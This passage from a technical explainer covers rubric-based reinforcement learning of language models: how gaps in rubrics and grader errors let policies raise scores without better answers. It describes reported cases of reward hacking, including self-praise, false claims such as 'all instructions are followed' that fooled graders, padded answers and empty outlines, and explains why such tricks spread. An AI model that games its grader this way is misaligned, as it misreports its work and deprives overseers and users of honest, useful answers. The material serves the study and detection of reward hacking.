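The other remedy is to keep changing the score. At each update, the person includes the qualities that currently give the most value for a given amount of resources. In the example, the lowest values offer the best return, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement at the start. Optimizing these successfully removes their advantage once all four values reach 5, and beyond that point diversity and well-being should replace them.

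Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the score guarantees improvement for as long as some qualities offer a better return than others. The proof assumes that the machine wastes nothing, that it changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and that the person notices changes in qualities the score leaves out. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

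A third option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss this option. Stopping at the midpoint of the table would give the best result, but someone would need a measure other than the score to know when to stop.

### The comparison with contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

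Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with the reasons for gaps in rewards. Most of these reasons also apply to rubrics, and the last column gives examples.

| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in reward design | Example in a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects | The author never imagines an answer that recommends egg white |
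| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money | A fault is too rare to justify an hour's work on a criterion |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | No known method can learn the reward | The grader can't tell whether a legal argument is original |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The developer means to add criteria after reading some answers |
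| The parties expect a court to fill gaps | A third party completes the reward | An expert reviews answers that the criteria don't settle |

Only the first three are obstacles, while the last two are reasons to leave gaps on purpose, because better information will be available later. So an incomplete rubric can be a sensible choice, provided someone revisits it.

Law and custom supply many terms that a contract leaves out, so a contract for peas doesn't have to say that they must be edible. Rubrics lack this support because a training program uses only the reward it receives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, expecting it to finish the course. The system scored highly by circling the same targets and never finished. A human player would have known that the point of a race is to finish it. A language model starts with many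 habits learned from human writing, which may supply some of what a rubric leaves out at first, but rubric training doesn't protect those habits unless a criterion covers them.

AI developers have one advantage over employers, whose workers have interests of their own. A developer chooses what the policy is trained to do, so in principle the developer and the policy have no conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from the intended one, since actions that do well on the stated reward can then do badly on the intended one.

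### When an omission does harm

Whether a gap in the rubric does harm during training depends on the gap's size and on whether raising the rubric score also raises or lowers the omitted qualities. A small step along the rubric gradient changes the total value of the omitted criteria in proportion to the dot product of the rubric gradient and the gradient of the omitted criteria. The omitted qualities improve if the two gradients point broadly the same way, stay the same on average if they are at right angles, and get worse if they point in opposing directions.

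A toy policy has two parameters and a rubric gradient of (2, 0). The table gives the relative effect of one small step for three possible gradients of the omitted criteria.

| Omitted gradient | Change in rubric reward | Change in omitted value | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| (−1, 3) | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| (−3, 1) | +4 | −6 | −2 |

All three omitted gradients have the same length, so the error that Proposition 1 bounds is the same size in each row. In the second row, the policy gets worse on the omitted qualities, but its answers still improve overall. The answers get worse overall only in the third row, where the loss on the omitted qualities is larger than the gain on the rubric's criteria.

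For most open-ended tasks, any rubric will leave something out, but many omissions are harmless in training. A rubric for burn advice doesn't need a criterion for spelling if the policy already spells well and gains no points by spelling badly, but it does need one for irrelevant detail if longer answers score higher. When a rubric is used for testing, a missing criterion can hide a fault the policy already had, even if nothing in the rubric encouraged it.

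The effect of optimizing for a fixed rubric can also reverse. In the recommender example, raising revenue and engagement increased the true value until all four qualities reached 5, and reduced it after that.

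## How training exposes the gaps

Someone writing a static rubric may read a few dozen answers before training. The policy then writes thousands at every update, and if some earn extra reward through a trick, training makes that trick more common.

### How a rare trick spreads

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the burn prompt. Seven tell the user to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, and each scores 0.70. The eighth gives the same advice, then lists thirty symptoms and complications, nearly all irrelevant to a burn without blisters. It scores 0.90 because the list includes numbness, which meets criterion 4, and no criterion penalises irrelevant material.

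The group's mean is 0.725 and its standard deviation is about 0.066, so the long answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. A short sentence about numbness would have earned the same two points, but no answer in this group contained one. GRPO gives each answer a single number, so it can't reward the useful symptom without also rewarding the other 29.

When a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many answers have each score, so an answer that gained only 0.02 from a trick would also have an advantage of +2.65. In most groups, other differences between the answers reduce the advantage from a small gain.

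A group can only teach the policy to prefer the trick if some of its answers use it and some don't. If answers use it independently of one another, the chances are:

| Share of answers using the trick | Groups of eight with both kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A rare trick spreads slowly at first. As it becomes more common, more groups of answers contain it and more updates favour it. Growth slows again when nearly every answer uses it. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a trick that raises the score on some prompts can spread to the rest.

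Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced reward hacks to study how they spread. In each of eight runs, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on either instruction-following prompts or HealthBench. One grader scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had the feature chosen for that run, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The chosen feature became much more common in six of the runs.

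| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which it took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. Features that often appeared in good answers tended to take off sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with whatever made those answers good. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

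In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after it took off. The exception was the fixed layout, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of attempts even when the researchers asked for it directly. Blessings on instruction prompts and the fixed layout on medical prompts never took off. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that both were too rare at the start, which fits the arithmetic above.

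The bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score the most. The score was 42.8 before training. It rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. In further runs with bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0, the tricks became common earlier when the bonus was larger. A natural bias in a grader is probably weaker and less consistent than a planted one, so the same problem may take longer to appear in ordinary runs.

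### When every answer meets a criterion

Good qualities spread in the same way, until every answer has them and the criterion that rewarded them saturates. The next table compares two groups of eight answers to the burn prompt, one from early in training and one from later. Answers earn five points for cool running water and one for taking off rings.

| Group | Answers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
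| Early | 3 mention only water | 0.50 | +1.28 |
| Early | 1 mentions only rings | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Early | 4 mention neither | 0.00 | −0.85 |
| Later | 1 mentions water and rings | 0.60 | +2.65 |
| Later | 7 mention only water | 0.50 | −0.38 |

In the early group, three of the eight answers meet the water criterion, which has the largest influence on the update. In the later group, every answer meets the water criterion, and the answers differ only in whether they mention the rings. Mentioning the rings raises an answer's advantage by about 3.0, compared with 0.4 in the early group, although the rings criterion is still worth one point.

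A grader's mistake would have the same effect. If none of the eight answers mentioned rings but the grader marked one as mentioning them, that answer would get an advantage of +2.65. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so they wouldn't magnify the mistake, but it would still be the only difference between the group's scores.

When all eight answers get the same rubric score, the rubric contributes nothing to the update, and only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, can still favour one answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that scores are almost always equal because every answer meets every criterion, rather than because every answer fails. In *RARE* (2026), initial criteria came to give all eight answers full credit more quickly late in training.

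Saturation can be a sign of success. If every answer tells the user to run cool water over the burn, the criterion has served its purpose, and it should stay in the rubric in case the policy starts leaving out that advice. But *RuACT* (2026) warns that identical verdicts can hide finer differences in quality. For example, eight answers may all name a warning sign, but only one may explain it clearly enough for a worried user to act on.

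A criterion can also change in effect while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift. Their example is "factual accuracy", which separates answers differently when most are wrong than when most are right. They propose detecting drift by scoring a fixed set of answers at intervals and checking whether the scores still correlate with the original ones. This would detect changes in the grader but not in the policy's answers, because the test set is fixed.

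### Three meanings of "new"

Researchers often say that training produces new failure modes. The word can mean three things, with different consequences for whoever writes the rubric.

| Kind of failure | What the starting model did | Could an author have foreseen it by reading the starting model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Never showed it | No |
| Rare | Showed it occasionally | Only in a large sample |
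| Exaggerated | Did the same thing in moderation, without harm | The author would have seen the behaviour but had no reason to penalise it |

If the starting model praises itself in one answer out of 1,000, a rubric author who reads 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing an example. A 95% chance requires reading about 3,000. Training produces that many answers quickly. In the runs for *OPD Before RL*, for example, the policy wrote 4,096 answers at every step, eight to each of 512 prompts. At a rate of one in 1,000, the first step would have produced about four examples of self-praise.

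Some failures that appear during training may have been absent from the starting model. Each update makes some unusual answers more likely, and the policy may then vary those answers in ways the starting model almost never would have. Absence is hard to prove, however, because a sample with no examples of a failure only puts an upper limit on how common it was.

Gaps that appear when a model exaggerates a rewarded behaviour are the hardest to anticipate, because the behaviour may have deserved its reward at first. For example, listing two warning signs helps a user with a burn, but listing thirty makes the advice hard to find. Longer medical answers crammed with claims are a similar case.

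*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with imperfect automated rewards, to separate failures that training created from those it failed to correct. When training had raised an answer's reward, a more reliable check was more likely than usual to reject that answer. This is evidence that training reinforced bad answers, but an answer that is newly wrong after training can still contain a kind of error that the starting model often made.

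*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to search for shortcuts in its training tasks before the main run, then kept auditing during the run because the changing policy might discover others. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. The tasks involved agents acting in software environments, not answers graded with rubrics, but the same reasoning applies to both.

### Answers that praise themselves

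*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports reward hacking while training Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative writing and other open-ended tasks. In early runs, which covered only a few skills, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite this project among several that reported self-praise, flattery and excessive length.

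Huang, Zhuang and colleagues collected answers with unusually high rewards, sorted them into recurring patterns and wrote a separate "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric" to counter those patterns. They used it in every later stage of training. Their system can treat such a criterion as a veto, so an answer that fails it loses the rest of its reward.

They say the defence prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, so they could train for longer. They don't report how often the tricks occurred before or after the change. The model found the tricks quickly, which suggests that some early answers already contained them. That would make the failure rare or exaggerated, not absent, but this is only a guess without counts from the starting model.

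He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem, with fuller examples, in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Another model generated the training rubrics, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, Maverick began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving high rewards.

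This all-or-nothing reward may have strengthened the incentive to use the trick. If an answer meets nine of ten criteria, persuading the grader that it meets the tenth raises the reward from 0 to 1. With equally weighted criteria and partial credit, the reward would rise only from 0.9 to 1. The strict reward produced the best score on the paper's benchmark, 58.1, compared with 53.6 for partial credit. But the benchmark also counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, so it favours a policy trained that way.

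He et al. responded by training a better grader and adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without "weird artifacts" such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other a complete last sentence. "Weird artifacts" is vague, but a grader can recognise self-evaluation without expert knowledge.

One example is a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them followed nearly every joke with a note on how it met the requirements. It then revised one joke, reprinted the set several times and was still repeating itself when the answer broke off.

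He and colleagues say that the two criteria "fully address" the problem in their experiments, but their comparison is qualitative and includes no rates. Removing the artefacts also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In another example, the prompt asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks, and the policy trained with the better grader wrote a tidy invitation with ten.

These examples look most like exaggeration. Chatbots often include a sentence on how an answer meets a request, which does little harm. But He and colleagues don't show what Maverick wrote before training, so the long self-evaluations could also have been a rare habit that training made common.

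### Claims of correctness in place of content

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. It compares two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. In the baseline, the small model copied finished answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric. In the paper's own method, on-policy distillation (OPD), the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's word-by-word predictions. Both methods were followed by reinforcement learning with the same rubrics.

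The rubrics for RubricHub's science questions have only positive criteria, so the policy lost no points for empty claims. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers for mentioning the rubric or containing assurances about their own correctness, structure or length, compared with 1.7% for the researchers' own method.

One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline's answer stated that it had presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it full marks. An answer from the other method, which included actual formulas, scored 0.648.

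Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again. They told it to ignore mere claims and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

| Scoring of the baseline's 4,096 answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After the grader marked 3,082 flagged answers again | 0.422 |
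| After the check on quotations | 0.404 |

The unflagged answers kept their scores, so the flagged ones lost an average of about 0.57. The original grader could evidently detect most of the empty claims once it was instructed to check for them.

The score for the researchers' own method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this doesn't show that the second marking was fair to honest answers, because it covered only the 1.7% that the search had flagged. A better comparison comes from held-out questions, where a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, applied similar rules to every answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the baseline scored 0.682 and the researchers' method 0.735. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829, so the collapse at step 600 doesn't represent every version of the baseline.

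At step 600, all eight of the baseline's answers received full credit in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric reward could neither strengthen nor weaken the trick there. A developer couldn't tell from the reward alone whether the policy had learned to answer the questions well or to exploit the grader.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the habit came from the larger model. They had instructed it to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have claimed compliance alongside real content. The small model would have copied the claims, and reinforcement learning would then have rewarded them even without the content, making a rare failure common. This is the best-supported example of that kind outside the planted tricks, although they don't report how often the larger model's answers made such claims.

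In another baseline run, without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy began using a different trick, writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, but did neither. The grader gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers as possible outlines, and regrading the flagged answers lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. An outline is harmless when a user wants a plan, so this case is closer to exaggeration.

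A penalty for claims of correctness would not have caught the outlines. The two runs suggest that the starting model's habits influence which trick becomes dominant, so a list of tricks from one run may not predict the tricks in the next.

### Criteria that fall behind

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, measured how a static rubric stops matching an agent's failures. Each agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and controls when it stops. Only the harness changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. The study therefore provides no evidence about amplification by reinforcement learning, but it does show that a list of criteria can become outdated when an agent's behaviour changes.

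In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks. A model examines the failed attempts, proposes criteria for recurring weaknesses and checks every attempt against them without knowing which attempts succeeded. The system prioritises up to ten criteria and uses them to propose changes to the harness. It adopts a change only if the agent then improves enough on separate validation tasks. For comparison, the researchers ran a version with fixed criteria.

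Chen, Yan and colleagues measure the share of current failures that the prioritised criteria detect:

> coverage = failed attempts that violate at least one prioritised criterion ÷ all failed attempts

On knowledge-work tasks with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the evolving criteria kept coverage high in most rounds, whereas coverage with static criteria fell progressively, especially in later rounds. Coverage is plotted only for this setting.

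Coverage can fall without any new failures. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks and the criteria detect 15 of the failures, for a coverage of 75%. If changes to the harness fix 12 of those 15, eight failures remain, of which the criteria detect three. The agent has improved, but coverage has dropped to 37.5% because the changes fixed only failures that the criteria detected.

The evolving criteria also have a built-in advantage on this measure because the system writes them after examining current failures, so results on held-out tasks are a fairer test.

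| Version | Knowledge work | Average over five kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Harness evolved without criteria | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| Harness evolved with static criteria | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| Harness evolved with evolving criteria | 52.0% | 53.7% |

With static criteria, the agent improved from 54.6% to 56.5% on average on the tasks used to develop it, but hardly at all on held-out ones. On knowledge work it did worse than the original agent, with 17 successes against the original's 20. That test has only 50 tasks, and Chen, Yan and colleagues report no repeat runs with static criteria. The average is more informative, and it suggests that unchanging criteria can be slightly worse than none.

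The weaknesses that the system identified on knowledge work changed from round to round. In round 1, the agent treated scripts as finished without running them. By round 3, it noticed errors but didn't look into their causes, and by round 4 it needed to check that a script had produced the right file. The original agent may already have had all of these weaknesses, but some later failures may have become possible only after changes to the harness fixed earlier ones, since an agent that doesn't run a script can't misread its error message.

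## Telling a missing criterion from a grading error

Grading errors and missing criteria need different fixes, but they look the same on a reward curve because either can raise the reward without improving the answers.

Suppose an answer to the burn prompt ends with "see a doctor if it looks bad", and the grader marks criterion 4 as met. This is a grading error, because the criterion requires a specific sign such as blisters or numbness. But the grader was right to credit the answer that buried numbness in a list of thirty symptoms and complications, so the fault there is a missing criterion in the rubric.

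A better grader would take the points away from the vague answer but still give full marks to the padded one. A new criterion against irrelevant material would penalise the padding without changing the vague answer's score. A developer who mistakes one problem for the other pays for a more expensive grader or more expert time without fixing the error.

Sometimes a grading error is easy to prove because equivalent answers receive different scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that required a new default for a file-permission setting in Django, a web framework. Four patches made the same effective change and no others. The grader gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24, and no criterion about the code's behaviour could justify the difference. Answers in ordinary prose are rarely so alike, so developers usually need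 a second opinion on the grading.

### Four training runs and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two faults. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. They ran each training twice, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the other training settings the same.

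A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers but had no influence on training. When the panel and the training grader apply the same rubric to the same answer, any difference between their scores comes from the grading. When the panel compares whole answers without the rubric and prefers the one that scored lower on it, the rubric may be missing a criterion.

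Before training, the researchers compared each grader's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

When GPT-4o-mini misgrades an answer, it is usually too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired it with a DeepSeek model in four training runs and set aside the quarter of answers on which the two models disagreed most. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of those answers. In one case from similar runs, an essential criterion required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it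 generously.

### The exploitation rate

A grader's average error rate understates the problem, because training favours the answers that the grader overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the policy has just started to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they compare the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint:

> exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

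Suppose the policy's earlier answer to the burn prompt was "Hold it under cool running water." Its new answer is "Hold it under cool running water for 15 minutes. Take off anything tight. See a doctor if it looks bad."

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel members who agree now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cool running water | 5 | yes | yes | 3 |
| 2. Cooling time | 2 | no | yes | 3 |
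| 3. Rings or other jewellery | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 4. A sign that calls for medical help | 2 | no | yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5. All three panel members reject the credit for criterion 4, which has a weight of 2, so the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. Criterion 3 isn't included because one panel member accepted it. Under a majority rule it would be included, and the rate would be 60%. The training reward has doubled from 0.50 to 1.00, but it would have risen to only 0.70 if it counted just the criteria that the whole panel accepts.

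The four runs gave these rates:

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong grader | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answer. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

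The rate of false credits among new credits can rise even when their number doesn't. If a policy gains 61 valid and 39 false credits early in training, then 21 valid and 39 false later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because real progress has slowed. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits also rose, so slower progress doesn't fully explain the higher rate.

HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader, support the finding. The medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

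The strong grader's rates of 15–28% are harder to interpret because they may include valid credit that the panel wrongly rejected. The researchers also compared all the graders with human experts, on separate answers to 100 medical and 100 science prompts, and the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. On an F1 scale from 0 to 100, the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 in both fields, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

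### Three kinds of grading error

For each of 53,447 false credits, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on what the grader had failed to check. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types. The examples here use the burn prompt.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Credits "cool the burn and take off any rings" when the answer doesn't mention rings |
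| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Credits "see a doctor if it looks bad" as naming a warning sign |
| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | Credits a cold compress as cool running water |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of error was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This qualifies the claim that policies keep finding new kinds of failure, since training in these runs mostly produced more of the same grading errors.

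However, the categories are too broad to distinguish a missing criterion from a grading error. They describe what the grader overlooked, and the researchers told GPT-5.4 to leave out any mention of the subject or content. A policy could switch from praising itself to writing outlines without changing the proportions, because in both cases the grader gives credit for content that isn't there. A fault that no criterion covers would not be counted.

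Telling the grader to be stricter may not prevent the most common error, because the grader already had instructions to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it.

### A stopping signal without an outside grader

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to check every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy a prompt together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same words with and without the rubric in view:

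> gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.3 with it, the gap is −0.5, so a typical token is about 61% as likely without the rubric as with it. A later gap of −0.25 would raise that figure to 78%. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

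In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's rubric reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and in some cases widened again, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, so a developer could use it to judge roughly when to stop training.

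This only works if the policy's answers stay good when it is given the rubric. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, so it could already meet most of the criteria when given them.

Stopping on time improved the panel reward only slightly. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the training reward peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81% of the best panel reward, while stopping at the smallest gap lost at most 0.13%. The gap also can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though judges who weren't given the rubric came to prefer the starting model.

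### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The main evidence for criteria missing from the rubric comes from the medical run with the strong grader. The panel of three models compared the final trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. It also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

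| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Grading errors can't explain most of this reversal, because the panel itself applied the rubric and still favoured the trained model. But they do make the drop in quality larger. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

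The rubrics gave far more weight to what an answer should include than to what it should leave out. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts into presence criteria, which made up 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which made up 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group. The imbalance was partly deliberate, since RubricHub leaves out penalties. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

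Longer answers also contained more false claims. When an answer to a given prompt met more presence criteria, it tended to make more claims and more mistakes, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The judges' instructions based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer with four errors in 40 claims would therefore score lower than one with one error in ten, although their error rates are the same. The nearly constant error rate suggests that the policy was padding its answers more than it was losing medical knowledge, so a criterion against needless material would be a better fix than more criteria about facts.

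The same checkpoints showed the same pattern, but weaker, on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, in which absence criteria account for 22.5% of the weight. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, conciseness fell by 1.38 and overall quality fell by 0.24. Excluding ties, judgements with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8% for the RubricHub rubrics. HealthBench's greater use of absence criteria may have weakened the pattern, but the answers to its prompts also grew less during training.

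### Whether missing criteria are the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and didn't test the effect of adding absence criteria to the rubrics, so their evidence on the cause is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains each configuration three times and changes the reward directly. It trains Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and tests it on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training.

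| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Usual weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with one general criterion added | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 36.7 |

The added criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it recovered more than a quarter of the lost score, which is evidence that the rubrics were missing something. But changing only how the grader's verdicts were converted into a reward helped slightly more. The paper identifies the weighted sum as the problem, because it lets a policy offset missing the most important decision with easy points elsewhere.

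A policy trained with the weighted sum answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in a long text. A criterion that checked only whether the advice was present would be met wherever it appeared.

The result doesn't rule out missing criteria as a cause. A grader that gives one overall rating can consider padding even if no criterion mentions it, so the overall rating may have worked by filling gaps in the list. The grouped criteria are better evidence against the weighted sum, because their wording stayed the same and the grader still had to check whether the answer met them. None of the changes brought the policy back to the untrained model's score.

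### Judges without a rubric have biases too

Mahmoud and colleagues' "rubric-free" judges had no prompt-specific rubric, but they did have general instructions to assess conciseness as one of five qualities, emphasise factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The instructions are sensible, but they favour the starting model's shorter answers. The comparison with human experts covered only individual criteria, so there is no direct evidence that doctors would have preferred the same answers overall.

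Other judges can reach a different conclusion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model's answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
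| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training and the writing better. They disagreed almost completely on science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the extra material as worth the length. The judges' preferences don't establish which answers users would want, so a developer has to decide.

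Judges also become less consistent when they have less to check against. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when the official answer was removed, every model's scores moved further from the consensus, and the amount of reasoning a model did began to matter. Agreement within a panel doesn't prove accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made model judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

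### Finding a grader's bias in the training log

A developer may not have a stronger grader, or may want to know when a trick first appeared. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify when a trick appeared from the training log alone. They used the six runs from their CHERRL system in which a planted trick had spread. The reference step for each run was the one by which the biased reward had diverged from the unbiased one and the trick had become common among high-scoring answers.

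The agent could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but it wasn't told which feature earned the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed at a trick, counted how often the trick occurred at different steps and searched more closely around the steps where it became more common. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for a general coding agent using the same underlying model. It cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time, missed the trick in three of the six runs, even when given the reward.

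The agent was better at identifying when a trick began than what the trick was. In one medical run, the grader rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". The agent dated the change to step 86, close to the reference step of 91, but labelled it "length inflation", even though it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who relied on that label might have shortened the answers without fixing the grader's bias toward closing phrases.

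Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is also unreliable. An exploratory version of the agent did this and dated a trick to step 631 instead of step 116, because it had found where the trick was obvious.

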